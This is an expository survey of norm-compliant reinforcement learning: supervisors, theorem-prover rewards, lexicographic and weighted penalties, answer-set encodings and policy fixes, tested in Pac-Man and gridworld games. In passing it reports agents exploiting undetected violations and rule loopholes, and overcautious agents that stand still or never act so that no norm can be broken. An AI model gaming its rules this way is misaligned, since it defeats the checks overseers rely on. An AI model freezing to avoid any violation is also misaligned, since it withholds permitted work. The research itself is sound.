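The formula requires that whenever the merchant is in danger, it has goods now and none in the next state. The formula does not discourage the merchant from entering dangerous areas, so the best route goes through both of them. The merchant gives up its goods to pass through, even where a safe path is available.

Read literally, the formula has the same fault as the one for the red light. Unloading does not move the merchant, so one step later it is still in danger with nothing left to unload, which violates the formula. The formula could be repaired by adding a condition from the dissertation's first statement of the norms, where the duty to negotiate applies only while bandits are attacking. Handing over the goods then ends both the attack and the duty. With this condition, the formula permits the route through both areas, although a merchant that meets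 the bandits with no goods still violates it.

The supervisor produced the intended route. The merchant collected ore in the northwest corner, handed it over in the first dangerous area, continued east while gathering wood, and reached the market without entering a dangerous area again.

For this test Neufeld used the second version of the supervisor, which tries each action in turn, because the first could not oblige the merchant to negotiate. When the merchant is under attack, the number of unfulfilled duties is as follows:

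| Action | Ban on being in danger | Duty to negotiate | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | violated | violated | 2 |
| Try to escape | violated | violated | 2 |
| Unload | violated | fulfilled | 1 |

No action complies with the ban, so the supervisor returns the action with the fewest violations. Later, when the merchant can choose between danger and safety, one move complies and the supervisor removes the other. The ban therefore still constrains the merchant after he has violated it, which was not possible with either formula.

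The ban on being in a dangerous place also had to be translated for the supervisor, which can only remove actions. Neufeld added a rule that whoever must not be in danger must not enter it, and four constitutive norms, one for each direction, under which moving towards a dangerous cell counts as entering danger. The designer has to describe actions in terms of states for the formula, and states in terms of actions for the supervisor. The second task was easier in this game because each move has only one possible outcome.

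### How much the comparison supports

Only the supervisor controlled a merchant. The shielding tool that Neufeld and colleagues had in mind, TEMPEST, was still under development, so they picked by hand the best routes that satisfied each formula. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a shielded agent would learn, or how often it would break the norms in a game with some randomness.

The two failures of the pacifist formulas follow from the general results about full and weak compliance, so they don't depend on the choice of route. A working shield would enforce the same inadequate formulas.

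The agreement on the environmental norms is less secure because the norms leave a loophole. The merchant may fell a tree whenever it is not carrying wood. It could therefore fell every tree it passes, leave the wood on the ground, and pick up only the last piece, earning the extraction reward for each tree without breaking any rule. The hand-picked route does not exploit this loophole, but an agent that learned to maximize its reward under the formula might well exploit it.

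The map also suits the supervisor. It is small and deterministic, and Neufeld designed the game to show the strengths and weaknesses of compliance specifications. The safe path past the second dangerous area is still open when the merchant must choose its route. The supervisor checks only the next move, so if the only safe path had branched off several cells earlier, the supervisor would have had no reason to steer the merchant onto it.

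Neufeld and colleagues suggested training an agent with several objectives, so that it would aim for full compliance wherever possible and settle for weak compliance elsewhere. In their later experiments with the merchant, violations affected what the agent learned.

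## Punishing violations during training and counting them

An agent could plan around its norms if it received the supervisor's verdicts during training. In the dissertation, Neufeld first let the supervisor remove forbidden moves from the training games, as it does in play. An agent trained this way never tries a forbidden move, so the move's Q-value stays at its starting value of zero. In a state where every permitted move has a negative value, the forbidden move has the highest value, so the agent takes it when it plays without the supervisor.

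Leaving the supervisor on during play did not solve the problem. In the small Pac-Man maze, the agent learned to cause the power-pellet accident, which the supervisor does not detect. Neufeld concluded that if some violations go undetected and earn points, the agent will learn to repeat them.

### A separate reward for compliance

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, leaves the forbidden moves available and punishes them instead. In this method, norm-guided reinforcement learning, the supervisor checks whether the norm base forbids the action that the agent has just taken. The verdict becomes a reward on its own scale:

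R_N(s, a) = −1 if the norm base forbids a in s, and 0 otherwise

The agent keeps two tables. Q_x estimates the points it will collect, as before, and Q_N estimates the discounted total of its future punishments. A policy is *maximally compliant* if no other policy has a lower expected punishment from any state. Such a policy may still violate norms where violations are unavoidable. Among the maximally compliant policies, Neufeld wants the one that earns the most points. This is a lexicographic ordering, since no number of points can make up for extra punishment.

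To find such a policy, Neufeld uses thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which goes back to work by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári in 1998. Each objective i has a threshold Cᵢ, and the agent treats any value above the threshold as equal to it:

CQᵢ(s, a) = min(Qᵢ(s, a), Cᵢ)

The agent goes through the objectives in order of priority, each time keeping only the actions with the highest capped value. Neufeld caps compliance at 0 and leaves points uncapped. Q_N is never positive, so a cap of 0 changes nothing, and the agent minimizes expected punishment first.

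Suppose a merchant can take a shortcut, which violates a norm immediately, or a detour, which leads to a violation two steps later in half of cases. The discount factor is 0.9.

| | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Points, Q_x | 80 | 50 |
| Compliance, Q_N | −1 | −0.5 × 0.9² = −0.405 |

1. The agent compares the compliance values, −1 and −0.405, and keeps only the detour.
2. It picks the remaining action with the most points. Only the detour is left, so it takes the detour.

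If the two compliance values had been equal, both actions would have survived the first step and the shortcut would have won on points.

The size of the punishment makes no difference here. With a penalty of 100 instead of 1, the compliance values are −100 and −40.5, and the detour still has the higher value. Neufeld proves this in general. Changing the penalty multiplies the expected punishment of every policy by the same positive number, so the same policies remain maximally compliant. The size can matter for an agent with a single reward. In the example, such an agent would take the shortcut unless the penalty was more than about 50 points.

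This result depends on the threshold being 0. With a threshold of −2 and a penalty of 1, both actions would get the capped value −2, and the merchant would take the shortcut. Raising the penalty to 100 would make it take the detour.

Neufeld also tested a weighted sum, Q_x + w·Q_N. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had shown that a large enough weight w leads to the same kind of policy. But doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling w, so someone still has to find a large enough number.

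The lexicographic method can overestimate points. Neufeld learns each table separately, and as *gTLO* (2022) points out, the usual update for one objective assumes that the agent's next action will be the best one for that objective alone. Q_x can therefore include 200 points for a ghost that the agent will later refuse to eat. The supervised agent has the same fault. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, correct this by taking the maximum in the update only over next actions that are best, or nearly best, for the higher objectives. They prove that the agent then converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under certain conditions. According to Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, the few earlier approaches were heuristics without guarantees and sometimes failed to reach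 the goal.

### The Pac-Man tests of 2022

Neufeld's main test used the small maze, which has 15 cells, 11 food pellets, one power pellet and one ghost. The norm base contained a duty to be benevolent. Eating a person counted as not being benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counted as eating a person. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts per game |
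|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary | yes | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | no | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided | yes | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

The lexicographic agent and the weighted-sum agent learned the same policy, so each norm-guided row describes both. Without the supervisor, norm-guided Pac-Man ate a sixth as many ghosts as ordinary Pac-Man and scored almost as well. It earned about 142 fewer points per game from ghosts but won more often, and a win scores 1,000 points more than a loss. With the supervisor, it ate one ghost in 1,000 games, in the familiar power-pellet accident.

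Eating 142 ghosts in 1,000 games does not look like maximal compliance, since the supervisor could prevent nearly all of these violations. The agent probably fell short because the guarantee applies to fully learned Q-values, and 9,000 games were too few to learn them. In *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schiehl (2023) trained a closely related agent in the same maze. That agent ate 118 ghosts per 1,000 games after 9,000 training games, and an average of 37 after 19,000.

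Neufeld also added a strong permission to eat the blue ghost. The retrained agents played exactly like ordinary Pac-Man agents, winning 68.5% of games and eating 0.851 ghosts per game. Adding this exception to the norm base changed the punishments without anyone editing the reward by hand.

The full maze has too many states for a table, so Neufeld estimated both Q-functions from a few features, such as the distance to the nearest food pellet. The lexicographic agent then stood still at its starting position, where it could not violate any norm. The weighted-sum agent learned to play, and after 300 training games it ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 test games. An ordinary agent under the supervisor ate 43, an agent with both norm-guided training and the supervisor ate 21, and an agent with neither ate 1,669. Neufeld suggests that norm-guided Pac-Man learned to avoid some of the corridors where two scared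 ghosts trap it. The difference between 34 and 43 could easily be chance, but the drop from 43 to 21 is better evidence that adding norm-guided training to the supervisor helps.

At first, permission to eat the blue ghost had no effect in the full maze. An agent can learn a distinction in the norm base only if its features also distinguish the two cases. One of this agent's features was the number of nearby ghosts of any colour, so it could not learn to treat blue and orange ghosts differently. After Neufeld replaced this with a separate feature for each colour, Pac-Man ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones in 1,000 games.

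### One verdict for two offences

Norm-guided training did not teach the merchant to be pacifist. The merchant learned the right route, through the dangerous area it could not avoid and around the other, but it fought the bandits when they attacked instead of handing over its goods.

This happens because the verdict is only yes or no. Every action in a dangerous area violates the ban on being there, so fighting and unloading both receive −1. Fighting also violates the duty to negotiate, but this doesn't increase the punishment. The compliance values are therefore equal, and the merchant chooses by points, of which it earns more by keeping the goods.

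An obvious remedy is to punish worse violations more heavily. Neufeld was reluctant to do this because someone would then have to choose the size of each punishment, which the method had made irrelevant.

*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) instead starts by redefining violation. Previously, an action violated the norm base only if the prover could derive that the action itself was forbidden, which caused problems when more than one action could fulfil a duty.

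The new definition works like the second version of the supervisor, which assumes the agent performs an action and looks for unfulfilled duties. A violation occurs whenever the prover can derive O(p) but not p. Suppose singing to the bandits also counts as negotiating. The constitutive norms are then simply "unload, attacked → negotiate" and "sing → negotiate", and either action makes "negotiate" derivable. If the merchant fights, the prover derives O(negotiate) but not "negotiate", which is a violation.

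Counting violations is now straightforward:

1. Build the theory from the norms, the labels of the state and the chosen action.
2. Run SPINdle once to get all the conclusions.
3. Go through the statements in the theory and count each p for which O(p) is derivable and p is not.

The count is zero exactly when the action complies with every duty in force, so one run of the prover supplies both the yes-or-no verdict and the number of violations. The punishment remains −1 however many norms the agent breaks. (The summary in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) has the punishment depend on the number of violations, which fits Schiehl's agent better than Neufeld's.) The agent stores the count in a third table and uses it only to break ties:

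1. Keep the actions with the highest Q_N.
2. Of these, keep the actions with the fewest violations at the present step.
3. Of these, choose the action with the highest Q_x.

This example applies both versions to a merchant under attack, with invented values for points. The merchant is still in the dangerous area one step later, as it leaves, and faces no danger after that, so Q_N is −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 for both actions.

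| Action | Q_N | Violations now | Points, Q_x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | −1.9 | 2 | 60 |
| Unload | −1.9 | 1 | 35 |

The first version breaks the tie in Q_N by comparing points and picks "fight". The second compares violations before points and picks "unload". Neufeld's trained merchant also unloaded, handing over its goods in the first dangerous area and then avoiding the second one.

### Breaking a norm now to avoid breaking it later

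Q_N comes before the count because it includes future punishments, so the agent can accept a violation now to prevent more of them later. If the count came first, the agent would choose the action with the fewest violations at each step, which would reproduce the supervisor's short-sighted behaviour.

Neufeld tested this on a map with four dangerous areas. After the first, the merchant could either enter the second and have a clear path from there, or avoid it and later have to pass through the other two. The trained merchant chose to enter the second area, and it unloaded its goods in each area it passed through.

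This result depends on the discount factor. Suppose the merchant receives one punishment if it enters danger now, and otherwise receives one after five steps and another after ten. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two later punishments add up to about 1.86, so the merchant should enter now. With 0.9, they add up to only 0.94, so the merchant should wait, even though it will commit two violations instead of one. Discounting is usually meant to make an agent prefer earlier rewards, and it is not clear why a norm should matter less because the agent will break it later.

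Neufeld proves that the policy minimizes the "expected non-compliance count". This is the expected discounted number of *steps* with at least one violation, although Neufeld describes it as the expected number of violations. A route with one step that breaks three norms therefore scores better than a route with two steps that break one norm each, if the steps come equally soon. The number of norms broken matters only when two actions tie exactly on Q_N. Such ties are common in a small predictable game, but where chance affects the outcome, small errors in the estimates could break them, and the agent would then never use the number of norms broken.

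Schiehl removes both problems by setting the reward to the negative of the number of violations. Q_N then estimates the discounted total of violations, and the agent needs no third table. Schiehl combines this with the learning rule of Skalse and colleagues, which also treats nearly equal values as ties. To test a contrary-to-duty obligation, he placed Pac-Man in a corridor between two ghosts, with a ban on eating ghosts and a duty to eat the orange one if Pac-Man ate any. When Pac-Man was free to stand still, it did so in every test game and lost without eating a ghost. When it had to move, it always moved towards the orange ghost.

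Schiehl's method also works with neural networks, at least in the small maze. After 9,000 training games, a network agent won 98.7% of its games and ate no ghosts. In the full maze, the same approach won 3% of games and ate 1,188 ghosts in 1,000 games. The norms were probably not the main cause of the low win rate, since a network trained only for points won just 17.1%.

### The normative filter

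Training with a theorem prover is slow because the prover has to run after every move. Many of these runs are redundant, since the number of violations depends only on the action and on the labels that the norms mention. Neufeld therefore runs the prover before training, for every action paired with every combination of these labels, and stores the violation counts in a *normative filter*.

The pacifist norms mention only two labels, so the whole filter fits into a small table:

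| In danger | Under attack | Violations if the merchant unloads | Violations for any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 2 |

The algorithm includes the second row, which never occurs in the game, because it doesn't check which combinations are possible. Each additional label doubles the number of rows, as it did when Neufeld and colleagues converted norms into formulas, so a filter for a long legal code could be impractical to build. Once built, the filter can also replace the prover when the supervisor filters actions during play.

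Building the filter for the merchant took 484 milliseconds. Neufeld reports these training times:

| Practice games | With the prover (ms) | With the filter (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 732.62 | 3.34 |
| 1,000 | 1,508.54 | 6.87 |
| 2,000 | 3,028.99 | 14.14 |
| 3,000 | 4,541.65 | 20.85 |

The filter reduces training time by about 99.5%, not counting the 484 milliseconds it takes to build. Including that time, the reduction is about 33% for 500 games and 89% for 3,000.

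However, the unit in the table is probably wrong. If 500 games took 733 milliseconds, each game would take about 1.5 milliseconds, but a single run of the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average in the Pac-Man tests, and a merchant's game has many moves. The times make more sense in seconds. The time needed to build the filter would then be negligible, and the time saved would be close to 99.5% even for 500 games.

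The filter speeds up training, but when the norms change, someone has to rebuild it and train the agent again from scratch, whereas the supervisor needs only an edited norm base. The trained agent is also harder to inspect, because all that remains of the norms is a set of numbers. Neufeld proposes a reporting module that would run the supervisor again whenever the agent chooses an action with at least one violation. The module could record which norms the agent broke and what else the agent could have done, but not explain why the agent learned to choose that action.

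### When one violation is worse than two

Counting treats every violation as equally bad. This is harmless in the merchant's case, because fighting violates everything that unloading violates, and also the duty to negotiate. Unloading would still be better with any positive weights on the ban on danger and the duty to negotiate. A count ranks two actions correctly whenever the violations of one include all the violations of the other.

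Contrary-to-duty obligations often have this structure, but one extra norm can disrupt it. Suppose the forest also has a ban on littering, and goods left on the ground count as litter. Unloading now violates the bans on danger and littering, while fighting violates the ban on danger and the duty to negotiate. Each action has two violations, so the trivial ban on littering offsets the duty to avoid violence, and the merchant fights because fighting earns more points.

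The new count fixes one fault of the supervisor's older lesser-evil score, which doubled the weight of a ban that appeared twice in the norm base. Two rules that impose the same duty O(¬eat) now produce only one violation. But the count still depends on how the norms are worded. If one rule forbids eating ghosts, another forbids harming them, and eating counts as harming, then eating one ghost violates two duties.

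Norms that differ in seriousness are a bigger problem over a whole route, because Q_N comes first and does not use the count. Like the lesser-evil score, this measure rates one murder as better than two equally imminent parking offences. Schiehl's reward has the same fault, and he calls it unrealistic for every violation to contribute equally.

The priorities in defeasible deontic logic settle only direct conflicts between rules. If two duties do not directly conflict but cannot both be fulfilled in practice, the prover derives both, and the agent counts one violation whichever duty it neglects. Neufeld acknowledges this limitation and suggests weighted violations as future work. The 2024 method also cannot represent deadlines or other duties that extend over time, and it never lets the agent break a norm because its task has become urgent.

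With weights, a designer could treat one killing as worse than any likely number of parking offences, but would again have to decide how large each punishment should be. The proof that size doesn't matter covers only multiplying every punishment by the same factor, so it doesn't help determine how much worse one violation should be than another.

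## Settling norm conflicts by weighing violations

If violations are only counted, a murder counts the same as a parking offence. A designer can distinguish them by giving each norm a numerical weight for its importance, as Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) did in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*. They wanted to handle conflicts between norms, where a single temporal formula gives an agent no guidance.

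### Why one formula for all norms fails

Suppose a building's security rules require a caretaker robot to lock the door at night, while its fire rules require the robot to leave the door unlocked. The compliance specifications are □(night → lock) and □(night → ¬lock). Their conjunction is equivalent to □¬night, because the door cannot be locked and unlocked at once. The robot cannot prevent nightfall, so no run available to it satisfies both specifications.

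Planning tools for temporal formulas usually look for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. Here the norms conflict, so that probability is zero for every policy, and the tool rates locking the door, leaving it unlocked and smashing it as equally good. The robot also has no reason to obey any other norms in the formula. This result is no more useful than that of standard deontic logic, where a conflict makes everything obligatory.

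This can happen even when norms don't contradict each other. Kasenberg and Scheutz's example is a vacuum-cleaning robot that has to keep every room clean at all times. A person keeps making messes in the rooms, and the robot sometimes has to stop to recharge, so it is certain to violate the norm eventually. The formula therefore does not distinguish a robot that cleans all day from one that never starts. Deleting the norm would be no better, because nothing would then require the robot to clean.

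### Suspending a norm at a cost

Kasenberg and Scheutz let the robot set a norm aside for a while and pay for doing so. Each norm is a pair of a temporal formula and a positive weight. The vacuum robot has four of them:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to come to harm | 40,000 |

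Each formula has its own automaton. At every step the robot chooses a physical action and, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If it keeps the norm, the automaton reads the step as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton skips the step and stays in its current state, and the robot pays the norm's weight. The total is

violation cost = Σ γᵗ × (weights of the norms suspended at step t)

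where γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in the tests. Suspending the cleaning norm for the first three steps costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. Suspending it for ever costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

The robot finds the cheapest policy by planning, not by trial and error:

1. It builds a larger decision process, in which a state consists of the state of the world and the state of every automaton, and an action includes the decision to keep or suspend each norm.
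2. It finds the regions of this process in which it can stay for ever while every automaton accepts. (The robot's run has no last step, so these automata accept or reject according to which of their states keep recurring.)
3. It calculates the cheapest way to behave inside each region, and then the cheapest way to reach one from every other state.

The robot does all this before its first move. After every step, it also reviews its history and works out which suspensions would account for that history with the lowest total violation weight. It can therefore decide, after seeing how a chance event turned out, that it had suspended a norm before the event.

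### The vacuum robot's choices

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried the method in a simulation with two rooms. The person changes rooms with probability 0.125 at each step and in most tests makes a new mess with probability 0.2. Vacuuming uses 2 units of a battery that usually holds 10, and waiting at the docking station restores 3.

With the cleaning norm alone, the robot vacuumed for as long as it could and then went to recharge. Docking suspended cleaning for only a few steps, whereas a flat battery would have stopped the robot from ever cleaning again.

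The other three tests involve conflicts.

| Situation | Cost of vacuuming now | Cost of the alternative | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that damages the robot but evaporates in three steps | 200 | wait: 2.97 | wait |
| Broken glass that damages the robot and injures anyone who walks in | 200 | ignore it for one step: at least 5,001 | vacuum |
| Broken glass, and the robot can warn a person who may be on the phone | 200 | warn and leave the glass: 103.96 | warn |

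The figure of 5,001 is the sum of 1 for the dirty floor and 40,000 × 0.125 for the chance that the person walks in. In the last test, the robot needs one step to reach the person, and the probability that the person is still on the phone by then is 0.8. The expected penalty for interrupting is therefore 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The robot leaves the glass on the floor forever, which adds the remaining 100.

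These choices are sensible, and the reasons for them are easy to see. But the four situations and their weights were all chosen by hand, and the last result depends heavily on the discount factor. If γ were 0.995 instead of 0.99, leaving the glass forever would add 200 to the weighted violation total, the whole plan would total about 204, and the robot would vacuum, even though nobody's view of clean floors or damaged robots had changed. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable to discount the wrongness of future violations. They point out that an alternative without discounting, the average violation per step, would ignore temporary violations.

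The method also requires knowing the probability of every outcome of every action, which a learning agent usually does not. It scales badly too, because each physical action has 16 combinations of "keep" and "suspend" with four norms, and more than a million with 20.

Kasenberg and Scheutz treat every formula as an obligation and do not discuss permissions or contrary-to-duty norms. Nobody can violate a permission, so it cannot have a weight, and a designer would have to write it into the conditions of the obligations. Their approach can still handle the gentle murder case. If the ban on murder and the rule that any murder must be gentle are separate formulas, a gentle murder violates only the ban, while a brutal one violates both and is correctly ranked as worse because the weights add up. A single compliance specification cannot produce this ranking.

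Suspension is less suitable for duties that outlast their trigger. Suppose a robot is subject to the norm "when the phone rings, keep silent until the call ends", but talks through all ten steps of a call. It could suspend the norm at every step, or just once, when the phone rings. With the single suspension, the automaton never registers the call, so the talking itself incurs no penalty. Since the robot minimizes its penalty, it will choose this option, and ten steps of talking will incur no greater penalty than one. The robot could escape a contrary-to-duty obligation to pay compensation in instalments just as easily.

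### Weak constraints

Answer set programming offers another way to penalize violations. In this form of logic programming, a solver searches for answer sets, which are sets of conclusions that satisfy the rules of a program. An ordinary constraint excludes every answer set that meets a given condition. A weak constraint allows such sets but penalizes them, and it has both a weight and a level. The solver minimizes the total penalty at the highest level first and uses lower levels only to break ties. Weights can therefore express trade-offs between norms, and levels can express strict priorities.

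Hatschka and colleagues use one set of rules, the "common core", for all the deontic puzzles. For each action, the program guesses whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. It discards any guess in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent omits an obligatory action or does a forbidden one. Each duty in an answer set adds a penalty of 1 at level 1, the lowest level, so that the solver does not add unnecessary duties.

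The regulations for the holiday cottage add two weak constraints when one writes them in the general form that Hatschka and colleagues give for exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations:

- Pay 1 at level 2 if a fence is not forbidden, unless the cottage is by the sea.
- Pay 1 at level 2 if there is a fence and a white fence is not obligatory, unless the cottage is by the sea.

For an inland cottage, the cheapest answer set for each outcome looks like this:

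| Outcome | Duties in the answer set | Cost at level 2 | Cost at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fence | no fence | 0 | 1 |
| White fence | white fence | 1 | 1 |
| Green fence | none | 2 | 0 |

If there is no fence, the answer set can contain the ban on fences, and neither weak constraint adds a penalty. If there is a fence, the set cannot contain the ban, because the program discards every set in which the owner does something forbidden, so the first constraint adds its penalty. If the fence is white, the set can still contain the duty to have a white fence, and the second constraint adds nothing. If the fence is green, the set cannot contain that duty either, so both penalties apply.

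An owner who is free to choose should have no fence, and one who already has a fence should have a white one. A green fence avoids a one-point penalty at level 1, but this makes no difference because level 2 takes priority. By the sea neither constraint applies, so no colour incurs a penalty and the program derives no duty to paint the fence. The encoding therefore penalises violations but not exceptions, a distinction that Prakken and Sergot insisted on.

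The answer set for a white fence inland contains no ban on fences, although the owner is violating one, and only the penalty shows that something is wrong. The penalty is enough for choosing between actions, but a court that wanted to know which rule the owner had broken would have to look up which weak constraint had applied.

Hatschka and colleagues use levels for conflicts in which one duty clearly outranks the other. In Plato's dilemma, a mother has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. The duty to help the child is at level 3 and the promise at level 2, so the only optimal answer set has her help the child. For a larger norm base, the designer states which duties outrank which, puts the lowest-ranking ones at level 2, and works upwards. Where several lesser duties together can match a greater one, the designer puts them all at the same level and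 gives each a weight. For example, three duties with weight 1 balance one duty with weight 3.

### The encoding in Pac-Man

Hatschka and colleagues then replaced the theorem prover in the normative supervisor with their own program and left the rest of the Pac-Man software unchanged. They trained the agent for 250 games and tested it for 1,000. Their results table repeats published figures for the theorem prover.

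| Norm base | Reasoner | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | theorem prover | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 10.1 |
| Vegan | answer sets | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 6.7 |
| Vegetarian | theorem prover | 94.0% | 1,414 | 0.010 | 0.790 | 9.8 |
| Vegetarian | answer sets | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 | 0.788 | 6.5 |
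| Weak vegan | answer sets | 89.9% | 1,204 | 0.002 | 0.043 | 6.7 |

The answer-set version took about a third less time. Hatschka and colleagues also claim that it eats fewer ghosts, but their figures hardly support this. With the vegan norm base, it ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games against 43 for the theorem prover, which could be chance. With the vegetarian norm base, the theorem prover's figures match the first test by Neufeld and colleagues, which had only 100 games. Compared with their later test of 1,000 games, the two reasoners perform almost identically. The answer-set version's winning rate is then not low either, so it doesn't need the explanation Hatschka and colleagues suggest, that their Pac-Man would rather lose a game than eat a ghost.

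Under the more complicated "weak vegan" norm base, Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless it has already eaten a ghost, and must stand still for one move after eating either. The ban on eating the blue ghost has the highest priority. Pac-Man ate 45 ghosts in 1,000 games, and 43 of them were orange, as expected from the priorities.

Like the theorem prover, the program evaluates only the next move. Hatschka and colleagues call this a weakness. Their example is the duty to see to it that a child stays dry, which requires keeping the child indoors when it is about to rain as well as not splashing the child.

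### Repairing a trained policy

Adam and Eiter (2025) extended the method to look several moves ahead in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider an agent that has already been trained when someone notices a missing norm. For example, a self-driving car may obey all the traffic rules and still overtake cyclists at an alarming speed. Retraining it would take time, and the car has to keep driving in the meantime.

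Adam and Eiter's solution is a policy fix, a new policy that departs from the trained one only as far as the norm requires. Each violation carries a penalty. The strict version minimizes the worst-case total penalty and, among the policies that achieve this, picks the one closest to the trained agent's own ranking of actions. A more flexible version maximizes the expected reward minus the worst-case penalty, so that the agent does not give up when it finds no compliant plan. Adam and Eiter used this version in their experiments, and in the game tests they made the penalty larger than the reward for any action.

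Calculating a fix for the whole future would take far too long, so the program plans only k steps ahead:

1. It guesses a sequence of k actions.
2. It checks the sequence against everything that the rest of the environment could do in those k steps, such as every path a ghost could take.
3. It chooses the best sequence according to the penalties and the trained agent's preferences.
4. The agent performs the first action, and the program plans again.

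To save time, the program can ignore everything more than r cells away from the agent.

Adam and Eiter first tested this in Gardener, a game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a target and kills any plant or frog whose cell it enters. The norm forbids killing. On 100-by-100 grids with only plants, the trained agent killed 11.2 plants per game. It killed about 6 with a one-step fix, and 2.7 with a six-step fix and a radius of 5.

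Frogs are harder because they move at random. Without a fix, the agent killed 4.0 plants and 2.8 frogs per game. With six steps and a radius of 3, it killed 0.86 plants and 0.64 frogs, and each step took about 1.4 seconds. Widening the radius to 5 raised the time per step to 6.5 seconds and did not reduce the killing further.

They ran Pac-Man in the maze from the earlier tests and in a larger one with four ghosts, playing 1,000 games per setting. The figures below are for the vegan norm and a radius of 5.

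| Maze | Fix | Games won | Average score | Ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ghosts | none | 92% | 1,559 | 1.65 |
| Two ghosts | 1 step | 91% | 1,209 | 0.02 |
| Two ghosts | 6 steps | 95% | 1,257 | 0.02 |
| Four ghosts | none | 81% | 2,581 | 2.28 |
| Four ghosts | 1 step | 78% | 2,023 | 0.09 |
| Four ghosts | 6 steps | 88% | 2,212 | 0.03 |

Adam and Eiter consider the normative supervisor equivalent to a one-step fix, and the one-step results are close to the supervisor's. In the maze with two ghosts, planning further ahead led to more wins but did not prevent more violations. With four ghosts, it led to more wins and fewer violations, and Pac-Man won more often than without any norm. A longer plan also keeps Pac-Man away from ghosts that would catch it, which may explain the extra wins. Each fix took at most 54 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for the game.

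The last experiment simulates a network router that stores packages of data so that it can deliver them again quickly. One norm forbids it to keep news for more than 10 time steps, and the other forbids it to delete government content that is less than 20 steps old. With a three-step fix, violations of the news norm fell from 5,290 to 370 over five scenarios, and violations of the government content norm fell from 287 to 88. All 88 occurred in one scenario, where so many requests for government content arrived that the storage filled up and some violations were unavoidable. The router's success at answering requests from storage dropped in only one of the five scenarios.

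*OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) extends policy fixes to deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network instead of a table. It applies fixes to the network's decisions and also introduces a method for building them into the policy itself. In their 2026 paper on deep reinforcement learning, Neufeld and colleagues raise two objections that apply to both the original and the deep version of policy fixes.

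One drawback is that the program needs an abstract model of the environment, so someone has to write rules for how Pac-Man, the ghosts and the pellets behave before it can plan. A Q-learning agent needs no such description. Writing these rules is easy for a board game and much harder for a road with cyclists on it.

The other objection is that policy fixes cover only maintenance obligations, which Adam and Eiter define as norms the agent must comply with at every moment. They do not cover a duty to do something once before a deadline. The short horizon would cause trouble here too, since a merchant who plans six steps ahead will not notice a sunset twenty steps away. Adam and Eiter mention contrary-to-duty obligations but do not test any. *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP Planning* (Schmitt, 2025) combines Q-learning with answer-set planning for such obligations in an extended version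 of FrozenLake, a practice game about crossing a frozen lake.

### Many small violations against one grave one

Weights and strict priorities can lead to different choices when one serious violation would prevent many minor ones. In the broken glass example, if the person has been warned and is in no danger, the robot can either vacuum the glass and get damaged, which violates a norm once (weight 200), or leave the glass for n steps, which violates the cleaning norm n times (weight 1 each).

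| Steps with a dirty floor | Weights, no discounting | Weights, γ = 0.99 | Strict priority for avoiding damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | leave it (50) | leave it (39.5) | leave it |
| 150 | leave it (150) | leave it (77.9) | leave it |
| 500 | vacuum (500) | leave it (99.3) | leave it |
| no end | vacuum | leave it (100) | leave it |

The figures in brackets are the penalties for leaving the glass, which are compared with 200. Under a strict priority, the floor may stay dirty for years to spare the robot one scratch, which seems wrong. With plain weights, the robot accepts the scratch if the floor would otherwise be dirty for more than 200 steps. But if we replace the scratch with a killing and the dirty floor with parking offences, the strict priority gives the right answer, while plain weights let enough parking offences justify the killing.

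Discounted weights give the same answers in this table as the strict priority. The discounted total for all future violations of a norm with weight w is at most w/(1 − γ), which is 100w when γ is 0.99. One violation of a norm with more than 100 times that weight therefore outweighs any number of violations of the lesser norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz weight injury 200 times as heavily as damage, and damage 200 times as heavily as dirt, so the three norms form a strict ranking in practice if the graver violation is certain and immediate.

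The two approaches again give different results when the graver violation is only a risk. Suppose that vacuuming the glass would remove a one-off chance p that someone gets hurt. Under the weights, the expected penalty for leaving the glass is 40,000 × p, which is less than 200 if p is below 0.5%, so the robot avoids the damage to itself and accepts the risk. Under a strict priority, it must accept the damage however small p is. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. Because every journey carries some risk of a collision, the car never leaves the garage.

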